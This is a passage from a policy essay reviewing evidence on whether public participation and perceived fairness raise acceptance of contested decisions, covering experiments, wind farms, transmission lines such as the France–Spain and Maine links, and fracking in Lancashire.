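Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, make the best case for participation on grounds of fairness. They drew on twelve experiments with 5,352 people in the Netherlands and Sweden. In all twelve, people judged a participatory process fairer than a decision by representatives, even when the result went against them. One scenario, described in the appendix, resembles a siting dispute, with the respondent's own municipality planning to open a reception center for 150 Syrian refugees. Werner and Marien argue that participation should be compared with ordinary representative government, not with an ideal in which losers are as content as winners.

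In the Swedish experiments, a direct vote raised perceived fairness in all fifteen comparisons, and the effect was significant in thirteen. Studies disagree about whether acceptance also rises. In two survey experiments reported in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen found that people considered a decision much more acceptable when it went their way, while influence over it generally made no difference.

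In a recent American experiment, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026, *AI and Collective Decisions*) measured both fairness and acceptance. They had 181 people vote on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, and told each person that the decision had gone against their vote. About half had earlier spent 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. The interviewed participants felt more heard than the others, by half a standard deviation, but they were not significantly more trusting of the decision or more willing to comply with it. One of them described link C: "When it went my way... they must have listened."

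Some participants also saw a display of other people's positions, with recordings of the experiences behind them. This raised trust by 0.71 standard deviations and willingness to comply by 0.34, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. But the researchers had selected the profiles so that the crowd appeared to oppose whatever the viewer wanted, and people may have trusted the decision because they thought they were in the minority.

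The display also raised trust much less among people who had given an interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees had invested more and so took losing harder, which would be a mild frustration effect. But the researchers recruited people with and without interviews separately, so the groups may have differed from the start.

In *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?*, the German researchers Billen and Bernhard-Rump gave people much more time to talk. The 1,552 participants spent ten days in online discussions about either euthanasia or the sale of alcohol, and then voted. Winners accepted the decision more than losers did, and the gap was smaller among people who thought the discussion had included diverse views. This is encouraging, but it has the same weakness as link B. The researchers could not control whether people believed the discussion was diverse, and people who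 took losing well may have remembered the discussion as more diverse.

Outcomes can also be the main influence on how people react to individual decisions. In a German study of how a university allocates topics to students, Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, found that reactions depended on whether the allocation was favorable, not on whether an AI or a human had made it. The study varied who decided rather than whether students had a voice, but it suggests that individual and collective decisions differ in degree here, not in kind.

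### Students, imagined decisions and a single answer

Most of the Swedish participants were high school students aged 16 to 19, who may care less about how governments work than taxpayers do. This is probably not a serious problem, because the travelers, a group of teachers and the national sample all reacted more strongly to the outcome than to the procedure.

The use of imagined decisions is a greater concern. The researchers also described the charity choice to some students as a hypothetical case, and in these two vignettes a favorable outcome raised acceptance by 0.51 and 0.53, compared with only 0.16 to 0.26 in the three matching experiments with real money. Several things could explain the difference, since the vignettes had few participants and the real classes had discussed the choice with people they would see again the next day. But imagined cases may well exaggerate how much people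 mind losing. They do not seem to hide a large effect of procedure, since a direct vote had little effect on acceptance of the real decisions either. The real decisions also had lower stakes, as a class party is easier to give up than a quiet street. However, Esaiasson and colleagues cite survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States in which procedure made no difference to people's reactions when the issue was important to them.

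The Swedish experiments also started from procedures that most people already consider normal. A referendum can add only a limited amount of acceptance if people already think the local council has the right to decide. Kim and colleagues found that the citizen forum had the largest effect on people who distrusted political elites and very little effect on others. Voice might therefore have more effect where people doubt the decision-maker's right to decide, as they may when a company decides alone, but none of the Swedish experiments tested this.

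Finally, the students answered right after the decision. Esaiasson and colleagues suggest that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over many years even if they do little for any one decision. Repeated losses could have the opposite effect. Marien, Kern and Muradova, in *The Effect of Repeated Losses on Legitimacy Perceptions*, had 2,146 people in Ireland vote in three imaginary referendums and randomly decided whether each person won or lost. After the first vote, losers scored 1.79 points lower than winners on a seven-point scale of acceptance. Among people who lost the third vote, those who had lost more often before accepted it less. Only people who lost all three became less trusting of the political system. Residents who have already lost fights over a warehouse and a highway may therefore resist a data center more than an experiment on one decision would predict, even if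 the town puts it to a vote.

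## Wind farms

Neighbors of a wind farm have more at stake than Swedish students deciding how to spend $290. They will see the turbines for decades, and a few will hear them indoors with the windows closed. They also start from unequal positions, because a developer needs some of them to lease their land and the rest only not to obstruct the project.

### Leases before hearings

*After the leases are signed, it's a done deal* (Elmallah and Rand, 2022) traces the planning of two American wind farms, Bent Tree in Minnesota and Blue Creek in Ohio, between about 2007 and 2012. It draws on permit files, interviews with ten people, mostly officials, and a survey of neighbors. Both developers first negotiated privately with the landowners whose fields they wanted. These landowners could refuse to sign, so they had influence over their own land before the public had any formal chance to speak.

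| Step | Bent Tree (Minnesota) | Blue Creek (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|
| Private talks about payment | Landowners hosting turbines | Landowners hosting turbines and some next-door neighbors |
| Public meeting before the developer applied | None | One, run by the developer |
| Public meeting after the developer applied | One, run by the state agency | One, run by the state agency |
| Hearing before a judge | Open to all | Open to all, but only registered parties could speak |
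| Final decision | State agency | State agency |
| Public meetings after approval | None | None |

The Ohio Farm Bureau Federation was the only outside organization that registered to speak before the judge at Blue Creek. Elmallah and Rand classify the public meetings as informing and consultation, two rungs of Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation that she considered tokenism.

Local officials at Blue Creek saw the private talks as the real decision. The paper's title quotes one of them: "after the leases are signed, it's a done deal". State officials and the developer disagreed, saying that residents could exert significant influence through hearings and written comments. However, the state agency could approve the wind farm whatever people said at the hearing, and objections carried little weight if the plans met state standards for things such as noise and distance from homes. The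 leases resemble the school board's bus contract in the earlier example, except that the developer signed them, not the agency that made the decision.

County officials had little advantage over residents. Neither area had hosted a wind farm before, and the officials who negotiated over roads and community payments got most of their information from the developer they were negotiating with. Officials near Bent Tree said the project had caught them off guard.

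The extra meeting in Ohio may have helped people hear of the project sooner. Of the neighbors who answered the survey, 73% at Blue Creek and 25% at Bent Tree had heard of the wind farm by the time the developer announced it. But only 64 people at Blue Creek and 18 at Bent Tree answered, so these percentages are rough.

Both wind farms were large enough to need state approval. Elsewhere a county or town may decide, and *Community Influence in Streamlined Siting Regimes* (Outka and Stokes, 2026) describes local control as a dominant model in the United States. Several states have recently moved authority between local and state government to make renewable energy projects easier to build.

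### What 1,705 neighbors thought

Elmallah and Rand used a 2016 national survey of 1,705 people who lived within five miles of a large turbine, near 250 projects in 24 states. *Attitudes of U.S. Wind Turbine Neighbors* (Hoen, Firestone and colleagues) reports that 57% had a positive or very positive attitude to their local wind farm, 34% were neutral and 8% were negative or very negative.

Some of this goodwill comes from people who moved in after construction began. They scored 3.90 on a five-point attitude scale, compared with 3.55 for those who already lived there. People who dislike turbines presumably avoid buying homes near them, so a community's average attitude can improve without anyone changing their mind.

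*Reconsidering barriers to wind power projects* (Firestone, Hoen and colleagues, 2018) therefore limits its analysis of the planning process to people who had moved in before construction. About 70% of them knew about the project before construction started. Another 28% learned of it when construction began or later, too late to object.

The researchers asked about attitudes rather than acceptance, partly because people might find it awkward to say whether they "accept" a wind farm. Their figures therefore don't measure how many neighbors accepted a project despite disliking it.

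Of those who knew about the project in advance, only about 17% had attended a meeting and 3.5% had spoken at one. Opponents were about three times as likely as supporters to attend, so a developer who judged local opinion by the meetings would have thought it more hostile than it was. About 41% thought the planning process was moderately or very fair, 22% thought it was slightly fair or not fair at all, and a quarter didn't know.

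### Openness, influence and a say

Firestone and colleagues then examined which beliefs about the planning process were associated with perceiving it as fair. Neighbors rated four statements on a five-step scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table shows how much higher perceived fairness (0 to 8) was with each step toward agreement. It also shows how each belief was related to attitude (1 to 5) among people who found the process equally fair.

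| Statement | Agreed | Perceived fairness, per step | Attitude, per step (direct) | Attitude, per step (through fairness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer was open and transparent | 48% | 0.955 | 0.121 | 0.240 |
| The community could influence the outcome | 23% | 0.351 | 0.087 | 0.088 |
| The community had a say | 35% | 0.205 | 0.000 | 0.051 |
| I had a say | 13% | 0.204 | 0.027 | 0.051 |

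The last column is calculated from the Swedish model, in which each extra point of perceived fairness was associated with an attitude score 0.251 points higher. One step toward seeing the developer as open was associated with 0.955 more points of perceived fairness, which corresponds to an attitude score 0.240 points higher (0.955 × 0.251).

The two attitude columns add up to 0.361 for an open developer, 0.175 for influence and less than 0.08 for either kind of say. A neighbor who strongly agreed that the developer was open would therefore score about 1.4 points higher on attitude than one who strongly disagreed. The same difference for having a personal say would be about 0.3 points. Neither kind of say had a statistically significant direct link with attitude.

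Firestone and colleagues conclude that perceived fairness depends more on how a developer approaches a community than on how much participation it offers. Taken at face value, this suggests that a hearing alone is unlikely to win people over. The study of dismissed workers also suggested this.

But all these figures are based on what people thought of the process after they had lived beside the turbines for an average of six years. Someone who can't stand the turbines may decide that the developer must have hidden something. The Swedish experiments showed that people judge the same procedure fairer when they like its result, and the American neighbors show several signs of this.

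People who favored wind power in general thought their local planning process was fairer, by 0.6 points for each step on a four-step scale of support, although their views can't have changed how anyone ran the hearings. People within half a mile of a turbine also found the process less fair than most people farther away, although the public hearings were open to both. When the researchers accounted for whether people liked the look of the turbines and whether the sound annoyed them, the link between perceived fairness and attitude fell from 0.251 to 0.137.

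None of these signs is conclusive. Nearby residents may have had worse dealings with the developer, and people who felt cheated may have become more sensitive to noise. Landowners with a turbine on their property thought the process was fairer than other people did, but they may have been responding to the money or to the private negotiations. The link between attitude and believing that the community had influence remained when the researchers controlled for the turbines' looks and sound, rising slightly from 0.087 to 0.107.

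Hoen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the full sample, where perceived fairness and attitude had a correlation of 0.635. Compared with a middle group, people who thought the process very fair scored 1.15 points higher on attitude, and people who thought it not at all fair scored 1.12 points lower. These gaps shrank to 0.55 and 0.37 once the researchers allowed for beliefs about wind power, property values and how well the turbines fit the landscape. The original gaps are probably overestimates, but the adjusted ones could be underestimates because a bad process may have caused some of those beliefs.

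The survey also left out every wind farm that was never built. Firestone and Hoen (2017), in *Planning Process Fairness and Attitudes*, say they can't tell how people judged the process at abandoned or failed projects. Some of those projects may have failed because the developer treated people badly. In others, residents may have had enough influence to stop the turbines, and they might well call the process fair. Such cases would count against the claim that participation gets projects built, even though they would count in favor of participation itself.

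### The same neighbors two years later

Sarah Mills of the University of Michigan and two colleagues surveyed people in nine townships with turbines in 2014 and again in 2016, as Michigan Public (2019) reported. Because 520 people answered both times, the surveys can show whether opinions changed, which a single survey can't.

Earlier research had described a U-shaped curve, in which people like wind power in general, turn against a particular project when a developer proposes it, and view it more favorably once the turbines are running. In Michigan, average attitudes stayed about the same between the two surveys. But people's views of the turbines' benefits and harms developed in two different ways, depending mainly on whether they thought the planning had been fair, and to a lesser extent on whether they had a financial stake in the project.

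Mills concluded that what officials and developers do during planning has effects long after the final approval meeting and may affect the community's next wind project, according to the University of Michigan's *Perceptions play big role in how residents feel about wind energy* (2019). These effects matter more to a county that hopes to attract several projects than to a developer who plans to build once and leave.

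The panel is less informative about which came first, residents' views of the planning or their attitudes to the turbines. Both surveys took place after the turbines had started operating, so nobody recorded what these residents thought of the planning while it was going on. Mills told WCMU (2019), a local radio station, that her measure of fairness included whether people thought the community had been able to influence the outcome. A resident whom the turbines kept awake in 2014 might well have answered no because of the noise. If she was angrier by 2016, the cause could have been two more years of noise rather than the planning.

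### Ontario and Nova Scotia

Comparing places with different rules doesn't rely entirely on people's memories, because the rules are on record. In 2009 Ontario took decisions about wind farms away from local governments, and commercial developers built most of the projects. Ninety of its townships and counties passed resolutions declaring themselves unwilling hosts. In 2010 Nova Scotia started a program for projects at least 51% owned by municipalities, cooperatives or other local groups. The program also required developers to show that they had engaged the public and had its support.

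Walker and Baxter conducted 54 interviews and collected 252 surveys for their comparison in *Procedural justice in Canadian wind energy development*. The survey figures below come from respondents living within two kilometers of a turbine, 127 in Ontario and 113 in Nova Scotia.

| Share who agreed | Ontario | Nova Scotia |
|---|---|---|
| I approve of how the wind farm was planned and built | 22% | 65% |
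| I had ample opportunity to voice concerns | 46% | 43% |
| I felt encouraged to take part in planning | 29% | 30% |
| Participation led to meaningful changes | 14% | 10% |
| The developer used bullying tactics | 31% | 8% |
| Residents' concerns were adequately dealt with | 18% | 34% |
| Turbines were moved farther from homes in some cases | 15% | 36% |
| I felt in control of whether the turbines were built | 7% | 10% |

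Nova Scotians were almost three times as likely to approve of how their wind farm came about, but no more likely to say they had been able to voice their concerns, so voice can't explain the gap in approval. The provinces differed more in how developers behaved and in whether people thought someone had dealt with their concerns, for example by moving a turbine.

This may be evidence that voice works by improving the project, although Walker and Baxter asked people whether turbines had moved and did not check the plans. Nova Scotians were also far more likely to say that turbines had moved than that participation had led to meaningful changes. Perhaps they thought the moves were too small to be meaningful, or that developers had made them without being asked.

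It is also hard to tell how much of the difference reflects views on fairness rather than support for the wind farm. Someone could reject the statement about how it was "planned and built" because she disliked either the planning or the turbines. In their statistical analysis, Walker and Baxter combined answers to this statement with answers to a question about support for the project. Of four groups of statements about the process, only those on the ability to affect the outcome predicted people's combined scores in the final model. That agrees with the American finding on influence, but a strong link is unsurprising because the combined score partly measured approval of the same process.

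Among people in both provinces who said they had had ample opportunity to voice concerns, 69% supported their local project and 17% opposed it. These figures don't show that the opportunity increased support, because supporters had fewer concerns to voice and so needed less opportunity before they called it ample.

The provinces differed in other ways too. Six of the seven Nova Scotia projects had six turbines or fewer, while the Ontario projects averaged eleven. Nova Scotia had designed its program after asking the public about energy policy, and the program's projects were locally owned. Walker and Baxter controlled for project size and ownership and found that neither had a significant effect. But with only three communities in Ontario, they had little chance of separating the effect of the province's rules from the effects of other differences between the communities. Fewer than one in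 five people answered the survey, and in Ontario, where several projects had met protests, angry residents may have been more likely to reply.

The chance to invest probably explains little, at least among people living closest to the turbines, since only 17% of the Nova Scotians surveyed knew about it. Smaller gestures may have mattered more. One woman said that when an elderly couple worried that their clothesline pole was too close to the site of a community project, workers dug a deeper hole and put up a sturdier pole. She doubted that a big company would have done the same.

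Opponents in both provinces made similar complaints about meetings. A Nova Scotia resident whom the researchers call Janice said that people could come and speak but that it "held no weight". A man in Ontario felt he had wasted his time because the developer had already decided how many towers to build. Their complaints sound like the frustration effect, although both might have been just as angry without a meeting. *Community Perceptions of Trust, Procedural Justice, and Project Support*, based on later interviews with 19 residents near two Nova Scotia wind farms, identified five factors related to trust and eight related to distrust, so community programs evidently do not remove suspicion.

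### Judging the process without knowing the result

Researchers had suspected for some time that these surveys failed to separate satisfaction with the process from satisfaction with the outcome. In *Public acceptance of offshore wind power* (2012), Firestone and colleagues studied two proposed wind farms off Massachusetts and Delaware and concluded that the two kinds of satisfaction might reinforce each other or have the same causes.

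Hankinson (2025), in *The Resilient Effect of Process on Perceived Fairness and Legitimacy*, used two survey experiments to separate people's views of a decision process from their reactions to its outcome. He randomly varied whether people learned the outcome of a permit decision on wind turbines before they judged how officials had made it. The outcome could not influence the judgments of people who didn't know it. Hankinson preregistered both experiments, which means he filed his plans in advance and could not choose the most flattering analysis afterward.

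State control and limited public input made the process seem less fair and less legitimate, even when people knew the outcome. But the process affected perceived legitimacy only about half as much as getting the preferred outcome did.

Local control kept its advantage even among people who did not know the result, which supports part of what the surveys seemed to show. People value local control and a chance to comment in themselves, not only as ways to get what they want. So when residents complain that the state overrode their county, they are not merely rationalizing their dislike of turbines.

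The experiments also cast doubt on the surveys' estimates of how much process matters. Imagine 100 neighbors of a wind farm who all had the same hearing, half of whom wanted the turbines. If getting one's way adds 20 points to a 100-point rating of legitimacy, supporters might rate the process at 60 and opponents at 40. A survey after construction would then find that people who rated the process higher also tended to like the wind farm, even though the process was the same for everyone. Hankinson's ratio implies that moving from state to local control might add about 10 points to both groups' ratings. That gain is worth having, but it is much smaller than the surveys would suggest if one attributed the whole correlation to procedure.

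The American survey is especially vulnerable to this problem because Firestone and colleagues did not sort projects by their actual procedures, since state and local rules were too varied to categorize. They could compare neighbors' beliefs about the process, but they could not compare, for example, projects with three hearings to projects with one. Their most striking result, the importance of an open developer, also remains untested, since Hankinson varied who decided and how much the public could contribute but not how honest the developer was.

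Hankinson's ratio suggests that procedure matters more than the Swedish results do, but the two are hard to compare because he asked about fairness and legitimacy rather than acceptance.

In *Landowner acceptance of wind turbines on their land*, Parkins, Anders and colleagues (2021) asked 401 owners of large farms in western Canada whether they would accept hypothetical wind projects on their own land or in their municipality. The landowners were more accepting when the developer involved the community, and also when the project included local ownership or payments to neighbors. This is the best sign so far that participation can raise acceptance of a wind farm and not just approval of the process. But these landowners may earn rent from turbines, and developers already try to win over such people first. They may also have assumed that community involvement would improve the plans. In a study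 of wind and solar projects, Miguel (2026) found that participation was associated with greater perceived fairness, but support still depended heavily on how people expected a project to affect them.

To find out whether a real siting process changes acceptance, researchers would have to survey people before a developer announces a project and again after the decision, and include projects that fail. *Conspiracy belief and opposition to wind farms* didn't follow an actual siting decision, but it surveyed a German panel of 297 adults three times, about four months apart. It asked how they would vote on a local turbine in an imaginary referendum and whether they thought the authorities keep important events from the public. According to PsyPost, suspicion and opposition each increased the other over time. If the same happens around real wind farms, some neighbors think a developer is secretive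 because they already opposed the turbines, and publishing more documents won't do much to change their minds.

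## Transmission lines

Some neighbors of a wind farm earn rent from it, and it may bring the county jobs and taxes. A high-voltage transmission line brings much less to most of the places it crosses, apart from any payments to nearby households. People there see the pylons, but the electricity mostly goes to cities farther along.

A line also crosses many communities, which makes it hard to give each of them a veto. For a line between France and Spain, officials asked 41 French communes to approve the area in which planners would look for a route. None agreed, according to *Question écrite n° 959*, a written question to the government from Mach, a local deputy. Even if each commune had a 95% chance of approving, independently of the others, the chance that all 41 would approve would be about 12% (0.95⁴¹).

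Governments therefore usually decide for themselves that a line is needed and consult residents afterward about its *route*, which covers where the line goes and often what form it takes, such as pylons or buried cable. Residents can have real influence over these choices but no say over *need*, meaning whether to build the line at all.

Suppose a line must pass one of two villages with 500 residents each, and 350 people in each village would rather not have it built. If the developer asks only which route they prefer, residents will probably choose the one past the other village. The consultation report will then list 500 votes for each route and none against the line, although 70% of the residents oppose it.

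### Residents' accounts from Norway and the UK

Some residents suspect grid companies of deliberately setting communities against each other. *Local perceptions of opportunities for engagement and procedural justice in electricity transmission* (Knudsen, Wold and colleagues, 2015) reports on 15 focus groups of three to eight people, held in spring 2013 near four proposed lines, two in Norway and two in the UK. Participants in both countries described the choice of routes as a "divide and conquer" strategy. One UK resident said that while communities argued over which of them should have the line, the developer could claim that nobody objected to the project itself.

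National experts had often already decided that these lines were needed. Norwegian grid companies assessed the need themselves, and the British government set its priorities in national policy statements. Participants in every group talked about influence. One Norwegian said, "The locomotive has started, and it follows the tracks," and many others also thought the outcome was fixed before anyone consulted them.

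But not all the complaints were about influence. Another Norwegian had spent hours with a working group on a proposal, and was bothered that nobody explained what was wrong with it. This fits the relational account of voice. Some participants also said that the grid company had adjusted the route in response to their comments. In the English town of Nailsea, one resident thought the company had made every effort to inform people, but added that "whether you agree with the result is another thing".

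Knudsen and colleagues chose places where they expected the line to provoke strong reactions, and they recruited participants through municipalities, the line projects and local stakeholders. They didn't measure acceptance. Their study is good evidence of what residents complain about, but it can't show whether better consultation would have made them more willing to accept a line.

Residents along one of the Norwegian lines judged the process about as harshly as people elsewhere, although the grid company abandoned that line in June 2013. Knudsen and colleagues note that one might have expected a kinder verdict. But the interviews took place that spring, so these residents probably didn't know yet that they would get their way. The comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether a favorable outcome changes how people judge the process.

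The survey evidence on these attitudes is correlational. *Public beliefs about high-voltage powerlines in Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom* (Aas, Devine-Wright and colleagues, 2014) summarizes an analysis of why some residents accepted a planned line in South West England more than others. Residents' personal characteristics explained 4% of the variation in acceptance, their relationship to the place also explained 4%, and their views of the project explained 31%.

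That 31% combines judgments of fairness with trust in the developer and the impacts people expected, so not all of it is due to procedure. A resident who expects pylons to spoil her view is reacting to the outcome, and that reaction may also lower her opinion of the consultation.

In *Measuring perceived procedural fairness in the context of power grid expansion*, Mueller and Keil (2020) tested a set of questions about perceived fairness in two telephone surveys in German areas affected by new lines, and found the set reliable. Using the same questions across studies makes their results easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether perceived fairness leads to acceptance or the reverse.

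### Under the Pyrenees

Residents challenged the need for a power line between France and Spain. The two countries' grid operators planned a 400,000-volt overhead line across the eastern Pyrenees, and France held a public debate about it in 2003. RTE, the French operator, told participants in its summary, *Le projet de renforcement des échanges électriques entre la France et l'Espagne* (2003), that the two governments had already decided to build it.

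The debate was not binding, but opposition was so strong that the French industry minister dropped the overhead plan and asked RTE for another solution, according to CGEDD's official environmental review, *Avis délibéré du 8 juillet 2010* (2010). Monti (2007) reports in *Premier rapport d'étape du coordonnateur européen* that nearly all the local and national politicians from the French border department opposed the line. Arnstein would have ranked the debate as consultation, but it worked almost like a veto because so many politicians sided with the residents.

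The project had been stuck for years when the European Commission appointed Mario Monti, a former EU competition commissioner, as mediator in September 2007. He identified three main complaints and set out to answer each. The answers below come from his final report, Monti (2008), *Rapport du coordonnateur européen*, and from Agence Europe's *After years of deadlock France and Spain agree deal to link up*.

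| Opponents' question | Answer in 2008 |
|---|---|
| Is the line needed? | Yes, according to an outside study: existing links reached full capacity for at least an hour on 97% of days in 2007 |
| Will more lines follow? | France promised no further link through the same department |
| What will it do to the landscape? | The whole cross-border section would run underground |

Monti first addressed whether a new line was needed. He held three rounds of meetings in France and Spain and hired CESI, an Italian engineering consultancy whose independence the opponents acknowledged. When a Catalan group asked why CESI's earlier plans for upgrading existing lines had disappeared, CESI (2008) replied in writing that its next report would cover them. CESI later concluded that an upgrade would not be enough.

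This gave residents more of a voice than in 2003 on whether the line was needed, but no influence over that decision. Others had made it, and residents got a serious explanation of it. The two governments had committed in January 2008 to choosing a solution by the end of June, and CESI didn't present its first results until March.

Residents had much more influence over the form of the line. Monti first suggested burying only the most sensitive stretches. After talking to residents, he concluded that only full burial would address their fears and recommended it, at an estimated cost of €500–750 million, compared with €90 million for an overhead line. The difference is roughly €7–11 million per kilometer over about 60 kilometers. The line as built is 64.5 kilometers long and entirely underground, according to Red Eléctrica's *Spain-France electrical interconnection*.

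Moving a line to the next village leads people there to object instead. Burying it helped everyone along the cross-border section and spread the cost across electricity customers in general, most of whom would hardly notice. Germany later took a similar approach. After opposition to SuedLink, a north-south line, it passed a law requiring operators to prioritize underground cable, as CORDIS's *Democratic supergrids* describes.

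By the end of 2008 the opponents had "stepped aside" while promising to watch the construction closely, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Microsoft Scourge Mario Monti and Volunteer Mediators Break Through Europe's Transmission Bottlenecks* (2008). Monti thought the study of need had made the line easier to accept locally, though he admitted that some politicians and campaigners still dismissed the case for it as purely commercial. RTE, however, gave much of the credit to the involvement of political authorities, according to a CESI summary (2011).

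Ciupuliga and Cuppen (2013) also used this case in *The role of dialogue in fostering acceptance of transmission lines* to argue that organizers of participation need normative and substantive reasons as well as instrumental ones. They may be right, but one case can't show that dialogue produced the acceptance. The meetings, the outside experts, the political backing and the buried cable all came within about nine months. Burial was probably essential, since the overhead plan had failed, but it is less clear whether the governments could have won acceptance by simply announcing it.

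The Catalan groups objected mainly to two other sections of the project inside Spain, which Monti's recommendations did not cover. Their members could attend his meetings in Girona, but the meetings did not get those sections buried. A survey comparing residents there with residents along the section his recommendations covered could have shown how much the meetings achieved without burial.

### A vote on whether to build

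Maine voters got a say in whether the New England Clean Energy Connect was needed, but only after construction had started. The 145-mile transmission line brings hydropower from the Quebec border to Lewiston, where it joins the regional grid. Massachusetts selected the project, and its electricity customers pay for it. About 53 miles of the line required a new corridor through western Maine's forests.

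Objections during the permit process changed some details of the project, though many opponents wanted no line at all. The developer, Central Maine Power, agreed to run the line under the Kennebec Gorge, a popular rafting spot, instead of over it. The state's environmental regulator then required the company to clear a much narrower strip along the new corridor and conserve 40,000 acres of forest.

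| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Utilities commission | Approved the line as needed |
| May 2020 | Environmental regulator | Granted a permit with conditions |
| August 2020 | Maine's highest court | Kept a first referendum off the ballot |
| January 2021 | Developer | Began construction |
| November 2021 | Voters | Rejected the line, 59% to 41% |
| August 2022 | Maine's highest court | Ruled that the ban could not stop the line if enough good-faith building had already taken place |
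| April 2023 | Jury | Found that it had |
| January 2026 | Developer | Began commercial operation |

Voters approved a measure that banned large transmission lines in the Upper Kennebec region and required legislative approval for such lines elsewhere in the state. Both rules applied retroactively to 2020 so that they would cover this project. The environmental regulator suspended the permit three weeks after the vote, and construction stopped until August 2023.

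The court was protecting a developer that had relied on valid permits. It did not say that voters had no right to ban transmission lines. The jury then had to decide whether the developer had built enough, in good faith, before the vote. In a separate ruling, the court upheld the developer's lease of a strip of public land.

The timing probably decided the dispute. Opponents had wanted a vote in November 2020, before construction began, but their first proposal would have ordered the utilities commission to reverse its approval. The court held that this went beyond voters' power to make laws. If opponents had put a valid ban on that year's ballot and won, the developer could hardly have claimed rights based on construction. As with the wind farm leases in Ohio, people got a formal chance to refuse only after commitments that made refusal difficult.

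The vote delayed the project and gave legislators a say over later ones, but the line that opened in 2026 is essentially the one voters had rejected. The changes to the river crossing and the clearing came from the permit process, in which opponents had no veto. In this case, giving people a voice in the route changed the finished line more than a statewide vote on whether to build it.

The result is also weak evidence of whether voting makes people more accepting. The vote measured opposition on one day across the whole state, including among many people who lived nowhere near the corridor. Energy companies with money at stake paid for much of the campaign on each side.

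The vote also didn't settle the matter for the developer, which lost and went to court. Opponents then had good reason for the kind of resentment Folger described, because they had won the vote and the line was built anyway. They may have been angrier than people who were never asked, but the vote count doesn't measure that.

### Asking before there is a route

Residents could have more influence if officials consulted them before deciding on a line. Tobiasson (2015), in *Public Engagement in Electricity Network Development*, recommends earlier engagement after studying the disputed Beauly–Denny line in Scotland. Norway changed its rules in 2012 so that a ministry now examines the case for large lines before detailed planning. This involves elected politicians, but not necessarily the people who will live beside the pylons. In France, the national commission for public debate (CNDP) has opened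 a debate on RTE's whole plan for the grid, which covers nearly €100 billion of investment. Participants in such a debate can question whether new lines are needed without having to argue for moving one to another village.

Most people don't yet know that a plan will affect them. One Norwegian landowner in the focus groups found the first maps so coarse that he learned only from the local newspaper how badly the line would affect him. If people can miss how a line will affect their own land, many will ignore a debate about national investment. They may then hear years later that the debate settled whether the line was needed, and feel no more consulted than before.

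Governments also worry about delays. *Improved stakeholder engagement process and transparency using geospatial cloud solutions* (2026), a paper on European grid planning, reports that 60% of major transmission projects are delayed by two to five years. Germany reformed its procedures for power lines more than ten years ago, partly to speed up construction by increasing acceptance. The grid grew more slowly than planned, which led critics to doubt that participation increased acceptance. Langenbach reviewed the research and thinks it does not support their doubts. Construction speed is also a poor measure of acceptance, because a line can be delayed for reasons unrelated to the people living nearby or finished on time because they had no way to stop it.

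Verheyen and Harrison (2015), in *Opportunities and restrictions for public participation in European transmission grid projects*, suggest that authorities could gain more acceptance by taking account of agreements than by adding to Germany's many participation rules. This is a legal judgment rather than a measured effect, but it fits the French case, where opponents stepped aside after winning specific promises.

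In August 2026, Maine regulators chose Central Maine Power to build another large line, from Pittsfield to Haynesville, using existing corridors (Tomaselli, *Regulators choose CMP for new northern Maine transmission line project*, 2026). Five New England states will share the cost. *New England Affirms Faith in Wind Energy's Future* (Eisen, 2026) noted that little information about the project was public. By October, the company had shown legislators a 108-mile route, and some residents were worried about their homes and farms (Tomaselli, *CMP shares northern Maine transmission route with legislators*, 2026). The line still needs local, state and federal approvals, and construction, which kept voters from stopping the earlier line, has not begun.

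## Fracking in Lancashire and Denton

Maine's voters rejected the transmission line after construction had begun. In Lancashire, in northwest England, county councilors refused a fracking project before drilling began at the site, and in Denton, Texas, voters banned fracking throughout the city. Higher authorities overruled the decisions in Lancashire and Denton.

In hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, a company drills into rock such as shale and pumps in fluid at high pressure to crack the rock and release oil or gas. This can bring heavy truck traffic, noise and a risk of pollution, and it sometimes causes small earthquakes.

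### Preston New Road

In 2011 the energy company Cuadrilla carried out Britain's first large-scale fracking at Preese Hall in Lancashire. The fracking caused tremors, and the government suspended fracking nationwide until 2012. By January 2014 the prime minister, David Cameron, was promising to go "all out" for shale, as Bradshaw, Devine-Wright and colleagues recount in *‘We're going all out for shale’*. Cuadrilla then applied to drill and frack up to four wells at Preston New Road, near Blackpool, and to explore for gas at a second site, Roseacre Wood.

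Residents had a chance to object, and the council sided with them. It received more than 18,000 objections to the two sites, according to The Independent. The county's planning officials had supported Preston New Road, Energy Voice reported, but the planning committee refused it by nine votes to three, with two abstentions (Evans, *Two plans to begin first fracking operations in UK for four years*, 2015). The committee cited harm to the landscape, residents' views and the roads, according to Landmark Chambers' *R (PNRAG and Frackman) v SSCLG and Cuadrilla* (2017).

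| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | County councilors | Refused both sites |
| February–March 2016 | Planning inspector | Held a public inquiry after Cuadrilla appealed |
| July 2016 | Planning inspector | Recommended approving Preston New Road but not exploration at Roseacre Wood |
| October 2016 | Communities minister | Approved Preston New Road |
| April 2017 | High Court | Rejected residents' challenge |
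| October 2018 | Cuadrilla | Began fracking |
| November 2019 | Government | Imposed a moratorium after repeated tremors |

The court judgment in *Preston New Road Action Group v Secretary of State* gives the dates up to the minister's approval. Inspectors often decide such appeals themselves, but the minister took these over because of their "major importance". He still followed the inspector's advice on Preston New Road, after an inquiry that sat for 19 days, according to the dates in his decision letter, *Preston New Road, Appeal decision*. At Roseacre Wood, where there were concerns about trucks and road safety, the government eventually refused permission in 2019. So the process could affect the outcome, even if opponents at Preston New Road had reason to think it couldn't.

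After the approval, opponents protested at the site and blocked the road outside. Some watched the site and noted when the pumps started and stopped. Bradshaw and Waite (2017) wrote in *Learning from Lancashire* that Cuadrilla could now drill without local political support or a "social license", the community's continuing consent. They expected local opposition to keep slowing exploration and to limit how much gas the industry could eventually produce.

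### What residents said

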